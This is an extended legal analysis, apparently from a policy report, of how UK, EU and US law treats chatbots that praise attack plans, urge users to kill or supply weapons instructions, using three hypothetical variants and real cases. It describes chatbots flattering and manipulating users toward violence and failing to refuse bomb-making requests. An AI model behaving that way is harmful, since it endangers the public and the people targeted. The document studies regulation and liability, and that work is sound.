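The liability of the person who created the terrorist-leader persona in variant 2 depends on why he created it. If he instructed the persona to urge users to kill and wanted users to obey, prosecutors could charge him with soliciting murder or under section 44, without having to show that a private reply was a publication. If he meant it only as a tasteless joke, he committed neither offence, even if the consequences were serious. The platform's position is much the same as the company's in variant 1, although a senior manager who had read the persona's instructions would find it harder to claim that its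 replies were a surprise.

In variant 3, the supporter of the banned group wants attacks to happen. If he trained the model to give practical instructions, section 5 is the obvious charge, with section 57 for keeping the model and section 58 if a court accepts that the model itself is useful information. He does not have to know that the attacker exists. Hall would find little to charge him with if the model only produces propaganda, but solicitation, section 44 and the "instigation" part of section 57 are available if he built it to persuade people to kill. An attacker who downloads an instructional model also possesses a complete copy of it, so the prosecution avoids the problem of proof it faces when people use chatbots online.

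## Online safety duties on chatbot providers in the UK

Prosecutors would struggle to convict a company that is merely careless about what its chatbot tells people, but the Online Safety Act 2023 requires providers of certain online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company that neglects this even if no court convicts anyone of terrorism. The Act became law in October 2023 and should be fully in force by mid-2027 (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*). Parliament wrote it mainly for social media and search engines, so it covers some chatbots but not others that are just as dangerous.

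### Which chatbots the Act covers

Under section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a user-to-user service is an internet service on which one user may encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared. A search service lets people search more than one website or database. The *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), from the regulator Ofcom, explains how these definitions apply to AI. Ofcom published the letter that November, after users of one platform had created chatbots imitating dead children.

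| Type of chatbot | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Users can share its replies with other users, or talk to it in a group | Yes, as a user-to-user service |
| One user creates a persona and others can talk to it | Yes, as a user-to-user service |
| It searches several websites or databases | Yes, as a search service |
| It can produce pornographic images, video or audio | Yes, but the specific duty is to keep children out |
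| It talks to one user, with no sharing, search or pornography | No |
| The user runs the model on his own computer | No, because there is no internet service |

According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot falls entirely outside the Act only if its users cannot interact with each other, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornographic content. A companion like Chail's Sarai, which only its creator talked to, could easily meet all three conditions.

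The persona of an Islamic State leader that tried to recruit Hall on Character.AI is different, because another user had made it. Ofcom treats everything such a persona writes as user-generated content, even if only one person reads it. On this view, the person chatting is a user who encounters content from another user, the persona's creator. A platform could reply that the person chatting generates the answers with an automated tool, and that no other user sees them. Section 55(4)(a) of the Act treats content that a user makes with such a tool as that user's own (discussed in Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*). No court appears to have decided between these readings, but Ofcom's fits the purpose of the Act better.

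Even if the Act covers a service, it may not cover every reply. A chatbot that looks up news stories online is a search service, but it may answer a question about explosives without searching. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* explains that images and videos a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally outside the Act unless they are pornographic. The same reasoning seems to apply to text.

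This limit affected Ofcom's 2026 investigation of the social network X over sexualised images created by its chatbot, Grok. Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way, according to *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) by DCMS, the government department responsible for online safety. DCMS accepts that two chatbots posing similar risks can be subject to different rules.

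### When a reply counts as terrorism content

Covered providers must carry out a risk assessment, take proportionate measures against illegal content and give users an easy way to report it. Ofcom's draft codes also called for a named person accountable for compliance and a well-resourced moderation team. User-to-user services must try to prevent people from encountering terrorism content, as well as removing it when they learn of it.

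Section 59 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines illegal content as content that amounts to an offence, for example because publishing or possessing it is a crime. Terrorism content must amount to one of a list of terrorism offences, including encouragement of terrorism, dissemination of terrorist publications and possession of information useful to an attacker. Ofcom and the provider therefore cannot decide that a chatbot's reply is terrorism content merely because it is extremist.

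A gap in the criminal law can therefore create a gap in regulation. If nobody commits a listed offence when a chatbot praises a planned attack, the praise is not terrorism content, however dangerous it is. The legal definition of terrorism also applies, so replies to a man who wants to shoot his classmates would usually not count as terrorism content unless he had a political or similar cause.

Soliciting murder is not on the list, but a reply that amounts to it would still be illegal content because the offence's intended victim is an individual. A covered platform would have to take the reply down once it knew about it, but would not have the stronger duty to prevent users from encountering it.

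### Whose conduct and state of mind count

Section 192 of the Act (*Part 11 Supplementary and general*) sets out how providers must judge whether content is illegal. They must treat it as illegal if they have reasonable grounds to infer that all elements of an offence, including the mental element, are present, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence might succeed. This is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Providers must use all relevant information reasonably available to them. What is reasonably available depends partly on their size and on whether people or software make the judgement.

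Because a chatbot has no mental element to infer, section 192(7) requires the provider to assess bot-generated content by considering the conduct and state of mind of "a person who may be assumed to control the bot or tool". If the provider knows who actually controls it, that person may count instead.

The rule in section 192 works well for an automated account that posts Islamic State videos on a social network. The network can infer that whoever runs the account supports the group, without identifying them. The rule is harder to apply to a chatbot that holds conversations, because the user, the persona's creator and the provider each control part of what it writes, and section 192 does not specify which of them counts as the person controlling it.

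In variant 2 of the running example, the attacker talks to a terrorist-leader persona on a character platform. The creator, who wrote the persona's instructions, is the obvious person to treat as its controller. The platform stores those instructions, so it can read them. If they tell the persona to urge users to attack politicians, the platform has reasonable grounds to infer that the creator intends to encourage terrorism. It would then have to treat the persona's private replies as terrorism content if sending them to one user falls within section 2 of the Terrorism Act 2006, which Hall doubts.

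If the creator seems to have been joking, the platform must also consider whether he could show that he did not endorse the words. If the instructions are harmless and the attacker coaxed the persona into approving his plan, the platform might conclude that the attacker controlled the persona. The attacker commits no publication offence by talking to a chatbot, so the same words would then probably not be terrorism content. The persona's public profile raises none of these problems, because a human wrote it for other users to read.

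In variant 1, the attacker uses a large company's general-purpose chatbot. If the chatbot neither searches the web nor lets users share replies, the Act does not apply and the company never has to make a section 192 judgement. If the Act were simply extended to such chatbots, the company would have to ask whether it had the intention or recklessness that a terrorism offence requires, because it controls the bot. A careful company would conclude that it had neither, and that its chatbot's praise for an assassination was therefore not terrorism content. This would be an odd result, because the precautions the company should take to comply with the duty would instead exempt the reply from it.

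Practical instructions would be easier for a provider to classify. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 does not require a terrorist purpose, so the provider could classify a workable bomb recipe as terrorism content without deciding that anyone wanted an attack. It would still have to consider whether the person who controls the bot had a reasonable excuse.

In variant 3, the attacker runs a downloaded model on his own computer, so Ofcom has no service to regulate. But the site where the supporter uploaded the model may be a user-to-user service, because one user posts files there and others download them. If so, the site would have to deal with a page urging people to carry out attacks. Whether the model file is terrorism content depends on the same untested arguments as a prosecution for possessing it.

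### The power to extend the Act

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, added section 216A to the Online Safety Act. The section allows the Secretary of State to amend that Act by regulations to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from "illegal AI-generated content" or from "the use of AI services for the commission or facilitation of priority offences". Priority offences, which include the listed terrorism offences, are those that Parliament singled out for the strictest duties. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains that an AI service is any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, even if that is only part of what it does.

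According to the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the regulations could give chatbot providers duties like those that already apply to social media and search engines, and give Ofcom powers to demand information, issue codes of practice and take enforcement action. They could exempt some services or set thresholds. They could also cover a foreign chatbot if people can use it in the UK and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its illegal content presents a material risk of significant harm to users there.

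The memorandum also mentions notices requiring providers to deal with AI-generated terrorism content. Under the existing power, Ofcom can require a user-to-user service to use approved technology to find terrorism content, but only content communicated publicly. If ministers copied this power unchanged, it would not cover private conversations.

The reference to facilitating offences may be more useful against chatbots than the reference to illegal content. The attacker in the running example commits the priority offence of preparing terrorist acts while he talks to the chatbot. Regulations could require the provider to reduce the risk that people use its service to prepare terrorist acts, whether or not any single reply is illegal. The provider would not have to decide whether its own state of mind made the reply a crime. Ministers could also amend section 192 so that providers ask whether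 the words would be illegal if a human had published them with the necessary intention.

By early December 2026, ministers had made no regulations under section 216A. On 8 December, DCMS opened a seven-week consultation on how to use the power. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and DCMS said it would lay regulations before Parliament later that year. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the government is asking only how to close the gaps, and that it proposes a new category of AI services under Ofcom's supervision. Terrorist content is among the risks the government wants to address.

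As well as chatbots, the consultation covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf, according to DCMS. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) adds code generators and mentions targeted exemptions. The terrorism duties will depend a good deal on how the regulations define illegal content. The definition matters less for sexual images of children, because possessing them is itself a crime.

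### Breadth, scrutiny and speed

Ministers tabled the new power on 2 March 2026, late in the Bill's passage through the Lords. The next day, Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, objected in *Round 2* that the power was extremely wide. It would let ministers amend any provision of the Online Safety Act as long as they did so for the stated purposes. He thought they could in principle even create new criminal offences, and suggested changing the clause to rule this out.

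Hall's other main concern was parliamentary scrutiny. Parliament approves regulations of this kind by a single vote in each House and cannot amend them, so members who agree with only some of the chatbot rules must accept or reject them all. Hall asked whether members would have enough time to examine the rules, and enough information from anyone other than the government and lobby groups. Ofcom would be well placed to advise them, but he doubted that it would comment publicly, because it sees its job as applying the rules, not arguing for changes to them.

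The government's main argument was that ministers needed to be able to act quickly after consulting, without waiting for another suitable bill. According to the *Delegated powers memorandum*, they did not yet have the evidence to write detailed duties into the Act. The memorandum describes the power as constrained and predictable because the new duties would resemble existing ones. In the Commons on 14 April, the minister Sarah Jones responded to amendments from Baroness Kidron that would have created criminal offences for chatbots. According to Parallel Parliament, Jones argued that regulation was more effective and proportionate than criminal law, and that its application to foreign companies was crucial.

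Hall accepted that technology changes quickly and did not argue that such powers are always wrong. But he objected to what the power permits, and the assurance about predictability only describes how ministers expect to use it. The argument that the power is needed for speed has also weakened, because the government took more than seven months after Royal Assent to open its consultation and the rules will not reach Parliament until 2027. It might have had time to pass a short bill, although parliamentary time is hard to find.

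Caroline Dinenage, a Conservative MP, told the Commons that the plan was too narrow because it concentrated on removing illegal content after the event, and that nobody would design aircraft safety rules that way. Her criticism is not quite fair to the existing duties, which also require a risk assessment and preventive measures. But section 216A does limit ministers to illegal content and priority offences, so they could not use it just to stop a chatbot from flattering lonely users in ways that might make some of them more receptive to extremism.

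### Penalties and enforcement

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for breaching its duties. In serious cases, it can also ask a court to order other businesses, such as payment firms and internet access providers, to stop dealing with a service or block it. DCMS says the same fines will apply to AI providers once the regulations bring them fully within the Act.

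Ofcom has already used the Act against AI companies. In early 2026, it opened investigations into X over Grok and into Novi Ltd over its Joi.com service, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*. The Grok investigation concerned sexualised images. Ofcom does not appear to have penalised any chatbot provider over terrorist content, and its most closely related work on terrorism concerns ordinary posts. In October, Ofcom (2026) announced that X had submitted its first quarterly report on how it deals with suspected hate and terror content that users report. That monitoring could cover chatbot output that a user posts on X, but not output that stays in a private conversation.

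Enforcement is often slow. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, quotes Ofcom's explanation that it must consult, gather robust evidence, consider human rights law and let companies respond. He regards such constraints as a natural consequence of giving a regulator wide powers. When discussing age restrictions for children in his March note, Hall raised the more basic problem that Ofcom may not notice that a service is breaking the rules, and if it does, it must still be willing to investigate. Breaches are harder to notice in private conversations, because a regulator cannot find a dangerous reply by browsing the web.

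### What duties can do that prosecution cannot

Ofcom can act before any attack, without having to prove that a chatbot influenced anyone or that a senior manager had a guilty mind. If moderators never tell their superiors about dangerous users, that failure could be evidence that the company's safety systems are inadequate. Ofcom can require the company to improve those systems, which protects future users in a way that convicting one employee might not.

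Prosecutors can charge the people who make a chatbot dangerous. The creator of the terrorist-leader persona and the supporter who released his own model are not providers of the services they used, so the duties Ofcom enforces do not apply to them. Police can arrest them, and a court can imprison them if the prosecution proves intention. Once a model that people download and run at home has spread, criminal law may be the only effective route.

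Neither set of rules clearly requires a company like OpenAI to warn the police about a user such as the Tumbler Ridge attacker. The Online Safety Act requires covered services to report child sexual abuse material to the authorities, but not planned attacks. The *Delegated powers memorandum* mentions reporting duties for chatbots only in connection with child sexual exploitation and abuse. Unless the regulations go further, whether a provider that reads a credible terrorist plot must report it will depend on section 38B of the Terrorism Act 2000, which in practice does not cover moderators who stay abroad.

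## EU law on provoking terrorism, removing terrorist content and defective AI

The EU has separate laws on inciting attacks, removing terrorist posts, AI systems that manipulate their users, and compensating victims. Some are regulations, which apply directly in every member state, and others are directives, which require each state to pass its own legislation. A French prosecutor, for example, therefore charges suspects under the French criminal code.

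The European Commission's *ProtectEU* (2026), an agenda for countering terrorism, warns that people use generative AI to create instruction manuals for attacks. In September, Euronews' *EU warns of new youth-led online terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (2026) reported that AI-powered bots were being used to boost recruitment and AI apps to research attacks. Recruiting and training terrorists are already crimes in the EU, but the law is less clear when a chatbot does either without any human intending it to.

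### Provocation, recruitment and training

The European Union's 2017 directive on combating terrorism requires member states to punish these four kinds of conduct, among others:

| Offence | What the person does | Must it reach the public? | Mental element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public provocation (Article 5) | Makes available a message that advocates terrorist offences and causes a danger that someone will commit one | Yes | Intent to incite a terrorist offence |
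| Recruitment (Article 6) | Solicits another person to commit or contribute to a terrorist offence, or to take part in a terrorist group | No | Intention |
| Providing training (Article 7) | Gives instruction in weapons, explosives or other techniques for terrorism | No | Knowledge that the skills are intended for terrorism |
| Receiving training (Article 8) | Receives such instruction | No | Purpose of committing or contributing to terrorism |

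Article 5 covers indirect advocacy, including glorification, so a chatbot's praise for a planned attack could be the kind of message it describes. To decide whether the message causes a danger, courts should consider who wrote it, who received it and the context. Praise sent to someone who has just announced a plan to attack may well be more dangerous than the same words on a poster.

However, Article 5 covers only messages made available to the public, so a reply in a closed conversation falls outside it. The directive does not define the public, but *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), which deals with removing terrorist content, refers to "a potentially unlimited number of persons". A prosecutor might argue for a wider meaning by citing copyright law. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice held that a hotel communicates television programmes to the public by sending them to its bedrooms, partly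 because successive guests use the rooms. But those guests can all watch the same programmes, while a chatbot composes a new reply for each user. Courts are also more reluctant to interpret criminal law broadly than copyright law.

Even if a reply were public, Article 5 would apply only if someone intended it to incite an attack. The directive requires intention for every element of the offence, although courts can infer it from the facts. Knowing that its chatbot sometimes praises attackers would therefore not be enough to bring a provider within Article 5. The UK's encouragement offence also covers recklessness. EU member states can criminalise more than the directive requires, because it sets only minimum rules.

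Article 6 is better suited to a chatbot built to persuade people to kill, because soliciting one person in private is enough. The prosecution does not have to show that an attack took place or link the solicitation to another specific offence. Attempted recruitment is also punishable, which would matter if the police shut the chatbot down before it had persuaded anyone. A developer's argument that the software did the soliciting should fail for the same reason as under the English law on soliciting murder.

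It is harder to convict a developer of providing training, because the developer must know that the skills are intended for terrorism. Merely releasing a model that anyone could misuse does not establish that knowledge. The offence of receiving training applies more clearly to users. The EU directive treats self-study as receiving training if the person actively pursues it and intends to commit or contribute to terrorism. A user who asks a chatbot about explosives in order to carry out an attack can therefore commit the offence without a human instructor. This is less clear under the equivalent British offence. Courts can infer the user's intention from the type of material and how often the user consulted it, both of which a chat log would record.

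People at the provider could also be liable, because Article 14 requires states to punish aiding and abetting. A user who studies bomb-making for an attack commits an offence, so a manager who knows this and deliberately lets the lessons continue could be an accessory, even though the conversation is private. If the chatbot only praises the user's plan, neither the chatbot nor the user commits public provocation, so there is no such offence for the manager to assist.

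### When a company has no guilty employee

Under Article 17, a company is liable if its leaders commit a terrorist offence for its benefit or if their poor supervision allows a subordinate to do so. The supervision rule covers only people under the company's authority, which excludes chatbots and ordinary users. A company that releases a dangerous chatbot has arguably failed to supervise it, but the company is not liable under Article 17 if no employee incited, recruited or trained anyone with the necessary intention.

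The offence must also have been committed for the company's benefit. A provider may earn subscription fees from a man who is planning an attack, but it is hard to argue that an engineer who secretly helped him did so to benefit the company. Benefit would be easier to prove if extremists set up a company to run a recruiting bot. Under Article 18, a company found liable must face criminal or non-criminal fines, and member states may also allow courts to close its premises or wind it up.

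Foreign developers can be prosecuted for these offences even if they work abroad. Each member state must establish jurisdiction over offences committed wholly or partly on its territory or against its people. A French court could therefore try an American who built a bot to recruit people in France, although France would first need to take him into custody.

### How France and Germany differ

Article 421-2-5 of the French Penal Code punishes anyone who directly provokes acts of terrorism or publicly glorifies them. Only glorification has to be public, so directly urging someone to attack can be a crime even in a private conversation. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or seven if the offender used a publicly accessible online service. A developer who built a chatbot to urge users to attack could therefore face a provocation charge in France, and prosecutors would not have to prove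 that a single user counts as the public. The developer would not commit the glorification offence if the chatbot only praised past attackers in private.

Section 111 of the German Criminal Code covers calls to commit crimes made publicly, in a meeting or by disseminating content. If a German developer wanted his chatbot to privately urge one user to commit murder, prosecutors would probably rely on section 30, which covers attempts to induce someone to commit a serious crime. Section 91 is more useful against practical help, because it covers giving another person access to instructions for serious violence that endangers the state, if the circumstances are likely to encourage such violence.

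German law also has a broader idea of intention than English law. A person who recognises that a result is possible and accepts it has usually acted intentionally. Prosecutors could use this against a manager who knew that a chatbot regularly gave terrorists instructions and was content for it to continue. A manager who seriously tried to stop it could argue that he never accepted the result. Accepting a possible result is not enough for offences that require a specific purpose, such as receiving training in order to attack.

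French courts can convict a company of a crime that its managers or representatives commit on its behalf. German law has no corporate criminal liability, but authorities can impose administrative fines on companies, including for failures of supervision. The directive permits either approach. Neither system treats a chatbot as an employee whose crimes the company is liable for.

Ireland took no part in adopting the directive, but Dáil Éireann, the lower house of its parliament, has passed the *Criminal Justice (Terrorist Offences) (Amendment) Bill 2025* (2025), which covers public provocation and training for terrorism. The bill matters for AI because many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin.

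### Removing terrorist content within an hour

Under the European Union's 2021 regulation, a national authority can give an online service one hour to remove terrorist content or block access to it throughout the EU. The order must explain why the material is terrorist content and give its exact web address. Before sending a company its first order, the authority must normally give it 12 hours' notice of the procedure. The regulation also covers companies based outside the EU that offer services there.

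National authorities had sent 2,032 removal orders by December 2025, according to the European Commission. The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026) reports more than 3,400 orders between July 2023 and October 2026, along with almost 190,000 requests for voluntary removal. If both figures start from the same date, authorities issued about 1,400 orders in the first ten months of 2026. As of April 2025, companies had removed the content in 92% of cases.

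These orders apply to a "hosting service provider", which stores information at the request of the user who provided it (the "content provider"). The material must also be available to the public. A chatbot's reply in a closed conversation does not meet these conditions, because the user did not supply it, nobody else can read it, and it has no public web address that an authority could put in an order.

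A user who posts the reply on a social network becomes its content provider, even if software wrote it. Unlike the UK's Online Safety Act, the regulation defines terrorist content without reference to anyone's state of mind. Material qualifies if it advocates terrorist offences and causes a danger that someone will commit them, or if it gives instructions for committing them. An authority can therefore order the removal of a bot's posts without deciding who controlled the bot or what that person intended.

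The regulation is harder to apply when a platform's own chatbot replies in public, as Grok does on X. The platform stores the post but is not a user of its own service. An authority could argue that the person who prompted the reply provided it, but that argument would be strained if the person had asked an innocent question and received a call for violence.

The European Commission has said that it will consider strengthening the regulation. The first step is its evaluation, which InfoEUROPA's *Evaluación Reglamento sobre contenidos terroristas en línea* (2026) dates to 26 November 2026. To cover closed conversations, legislators would have to drop the requirement that content be disseminated to the public and explain why a private chat with software deserves less protection than email, which the regulation excludes. A one-hour removal deadline would achieve little anyway, because the user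 would already have read the reply.

### The hosting exemption and warning the police

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, sets general rules for online services in the EU. Article 6 protects a host from liability for illegal material it stores at a user's request, as long as the host does not know about the material and acts quickly once it does. A character platform can rely on this protection for a persona's profile, which a user wrote, but will struggle to do so for the persona's replies, because the platform's own system generates them. Even where the exemption does not apply, a prosecutor or claimant must still establish an offence or a civil wrong.

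On 31 August, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT is now a "very large online search engine" (*Gesetz über digitale Dienste*, 2026). This classification shows how hard it is to fit chatbots into the DSA. The Commission enforces the rules for the largest services, while national authorities supervise smaller ones, which have fewer duties (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). OpenAI has until the end of December to meet extra requirements, including assessing and reducing risks from illegal content and risks to public security (The Brussels Times, *Stricter EU oversight targets ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under new legal powers*, 2026).

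The EU's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine may not cover conversations in which it encourages an attack. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, contrasts a request for the names of election candidates, which the rules should now cover, with a discussion of whom to vote for, which they may not. On that reasoning, the DSA would cover a search for a politician's address but perhaps not weeks of ChatGPT praising a user's plan to kill him. Stan argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its output was other people's material, which could have helped OpenAI claim the hosting exemption.

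Article 18 of the DSA is less noticed but could be more important for preventing attacks. It requires hosts to alert the police or judicial authorities promptly if they become aware of information that raises a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has taken place, is taking place or is likely to take place. The European Commission notes that such crimes may include terrorism, and that a board of national regulators is preparing practical advice on the duty.

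This duty applies to a chatbot provider only if it is a host. The provider does not host the chatbot's replies in the ordinary sense, but there is a good argument that it hosts the user's messages, because it stores them, usually so that the user can return to the conversation. If so, a provider whose staff read a credible plan would have to report it, even though the replies have no protection under Article 6. The danger would not have to be imminent, so OpenAI's reason for not reporting the Tumbler Ridge attacker would be a weak defence if similar events happened in the EU. The duty depends on what the provider actually knows, and the DSA imposes no general obligation to monitor users.

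### What the AI Act adds

Article 5 of the AI Act, a 2024 regulation, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The harm can be to someone else, such as the victim of an attack. The Act does not make encouraging terrorism an offence.

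According to the European Commission, the ban covers chatbots that manipulate users into committing terrorist offences. The Commission's agenda gives August 2026 as the date the ban starts to apply, but under the Act's timetable it has applied since February 2025. Most of the Act's remaining rules were due to apply in August 2026. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

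The ban avoids two problems with the criminal law, because it covers private conversations and does not require any employee to want an attack. But authorities would still have to prove manipulation. A chatbot that agrees with everything a user writes may be dangerous without using a purposefully manipulative technique, although a company that deliberately designed it to flatter users and keep them talking would have a weaker defence. Authorities would also have to show that the manipulation changed the user's decision, which would be hard, especially in a case like Chail's, where the user had planned the attack before he started using the chatbot.

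A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this distorts the person's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. This ban may be easier to apply to children and people with serious mental illness. Almost a third of terrorist suspects in the EU in 2024 were under 20, and the youngest was 12, according to the European Commission. Loneliness alone would probably not count as such a vulnerability. Neither ban is aimed at a chatbot that only answers a question about explosives.

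The Act places separate duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft, report serious incidents, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. A killing that followed a chatbot's advice might be reportable, because the Act defines serious incidents to include malfunctions that lead indirectly to a death. Whether giving the advice was a malfunction would be disputed.

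The European Commission argues that developers must address the risk of radicalisation if large models amplify harmful manipulation. This is a reasonable reading of duties that mention public security, but the Act addresses risks that can spread widely, so a developer could argue that one user's conversation is not a systemic risk. That argument would be weaker if tests showed that the model repeatedly encouraged attackers, since millions of people may use it.

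Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require changes, restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn, and fine its developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers are useful when weak testing makes many conversations dangerous, because the Commission does not have to link the testing to a particular attack.

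Legislators have since amended the Act. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in June that the Council, which represents member states' governments, had given final approval to the simpler rules. In its original proposal of November 2025, the Commission mainly sought to delay the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and policing, and kept the ban on manipulation. It also sought to put its AI Office in charge of supervising AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, which would include many of the best-known chatbots.

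### What a victim would have to prove

These regulatory fines do not compensate people who are injured. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people harmed by an AI system sue whoever was at fault. Under the directive, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year.

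The withdrawal probably hurt victims of terrorism less than it might seem. The proposed presumption would have linked the company's fault to the chatbot's reply, but the victim would still have had to prove that the reply led to the attack, which is the hardest part of most cases involving encouragement.

The main EU law on compensation is the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Unlike its 1985 predecessor, it expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. A chatbot released earlier generally remains under the old rules, although a later substantial modification may bring it under the new ones.

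A victim must prove that he suffered a kind of harm the directive covers, that the product was defective, and that the defect caused the harm. He does not have to prove fault, and he need not have used the chatbot himself. The harms covered include death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so a bystander shot by a chatbot user would easily meet the first requirement.

On defectiveness, the defendant would first argue that the complaint concerns information, which is not a product according to the directive's recitals. In a 2021 case under the old rules, the Court of Justice held that printing dangerous health advice did not make a newspaper defective. An Austrian columnist had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader was injured. A chatbot provider could argue that giving instructions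 for an attack likewise does not make a chatbot defective.

A chatbot differs significantly from the newspaper, which printed someone's advice, because it is software meant to generate answers and refuse some requests. The victim could argue that its failure to refuse is a defect, just as a failure to brake would be a defect in a car's software. This is probably the best way to present the claim, but the Court of Justice has not settled the question.

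A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, the product's ability to learn and the needs of the people it is meant for. Published tests of chatbots would help a victim show that misuse by attackers is foreseeable. The victim could also point to the chatbots that did best in those tests, but under the directive a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

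Some presumptions make the victim's case easier to prove. The court will presume a defect if the victim presents a plausible claim and the company disobeys a court order to disclose evidence, or if the product did not comply with mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of the AI Act might qualify, although the company could dispute whether the particular rule is a product safety requirement. If technical complexity makes a defect or causation excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume either or both if the victim shows that what is presumed is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

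Causation will still be the main dispute in many cases. Under the directive, a company cannot reduce its liability just because a third party also contributed to the harm. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a security flaw. This rule helps a victim who can show that the chatbot supplied a crucial technique the attacker could not easily have found elsewhere, but not if the chatbot only praised a plan the attacker would have carried out anyway.

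The victim could also sue for negligence or another civil wrong under national law. In Germany, a person who culpably breaks a law intended to protect others may have to compensate them. A victim could argue that the AI Act's ban on manipulation is such a law because it expressly covers harm to other people. If the company knew about the plan and failed to alert the police, the victim could make a similar argument about the DSA's reporting duty. That claim would have the advantage of not requiring proof that any reply had influenced the attacker.

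### The three variants in the EU

Suppose the man in the running example lives in an EU country bound by the terrorism directive and attacks a politician there. If he had the terrorist aim that EU law requires and used the chatbot to learn how to carry out the attack, then before the attack he had already committed the separate offence of receiving training.

In variant 1, the large company has no intention of inciting, recruiting or training the user, so prosecutors have little to charge it with. Regulators have stronger grounds to act under the AI Act if the company tested its model badly or designed the chatbot to manipulate users. The politician, or his family if he died, could sue under the new product liability rules. The claim would be much more likely to succeed if the chatbot explained how to defeat his security than if it only praised the plan. If an employee had read the messages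 and suspected an attack, the company might also have broken its duty to alert the police.

In variant 2, the creator of the terrorist-leader persona commits public provocation if he wrote its profile to incite attacks and the profile creates a real danger of an attack. If he meant it as a joke, he lacks the intention that the directive requires, but British prosecutors could try to prove that he was reckless. An authority could order the platform to remove the profile within an hour, whatever the creator intended. Under product liability law, the platform would be the chatbot's manufacturer, and the company that supplied the underlying model could also be liable if a defect in the model made the chatbot defective.

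In variant 3, the supporter who released his own model wants attacks to happen. Prosecutors could charge him with recruitment if he built the model to persuade people to carry out attacks. If he gave the model to the banned group, Article 4 of the terrorism directive may offer a simpler charge, because it covers supplying information or material resources to a terrorist group while knowing that this will contribute to its crimes. He need not know the man who later downloads the model.

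The civil and regulatory rules have much less effect on him. The Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and the AI Act's market rules are mostly aimed at commercial suppliers. An authority could order a hosting site to remove a page that calls for attacks. It could also try to have the model file removed by arguing that the file is material that provides instruction for terrorism, but people who had already downloaded the file would still have it.

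## US criminal law and the First Amendment

The US has no equivalent of the British and European offences of encouraging terrorism. Under the Supreme Court's decisions, the First Amendment protects most calls for violence. A person who helps an attacker, or urges someone to commit a specific crime, can still go to prison. But prosecutors must prove intention or knowledge, which they will seldom be able to do against a company whose chatbot produced the words.

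### Why advocating terrorism is usually legal

In the early twentieth century, many states made it a crime to advocate violence as a means of political change. The Supreme Court upheld one of these laws in *Whitney v. California* (1927), but overruled that decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had invited a television reporter to film a rally at which hooded men, some of them armed, burned a cross. He said that if the government went on suppressing white people, there might have to be some "revengeance". Ohio convicted him of advocating violence, and the Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

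Since *Brandenburg*, the government can punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. The Court applied the test strictly in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973). As police cleared a street of antiwar demonstrators, one demonstrator said they would take the street "later". The Court held that this was at most a call for illegal action at some indefinite future time, so Indiana could not punish it.

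An American version of section 1 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2006 would fail this test because section 1 covers glorification, allows conviction for recklessness, and applies even if nobody is likely to act on the words.

### Private encouragement under *Brandenburg*

Intention is the hardest requirement to meet when a chatbot produced the encouragement, because a chatbot has no intention in law and its provider rarely wants an attack. Knowing that the product sometimes praises attackers is not enough. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed states to punish threats made recklessly, but it noted that incitement requires something closer to purpose or knowledge. But a person who builds a chatbot to make its users kill has the necessary intention.

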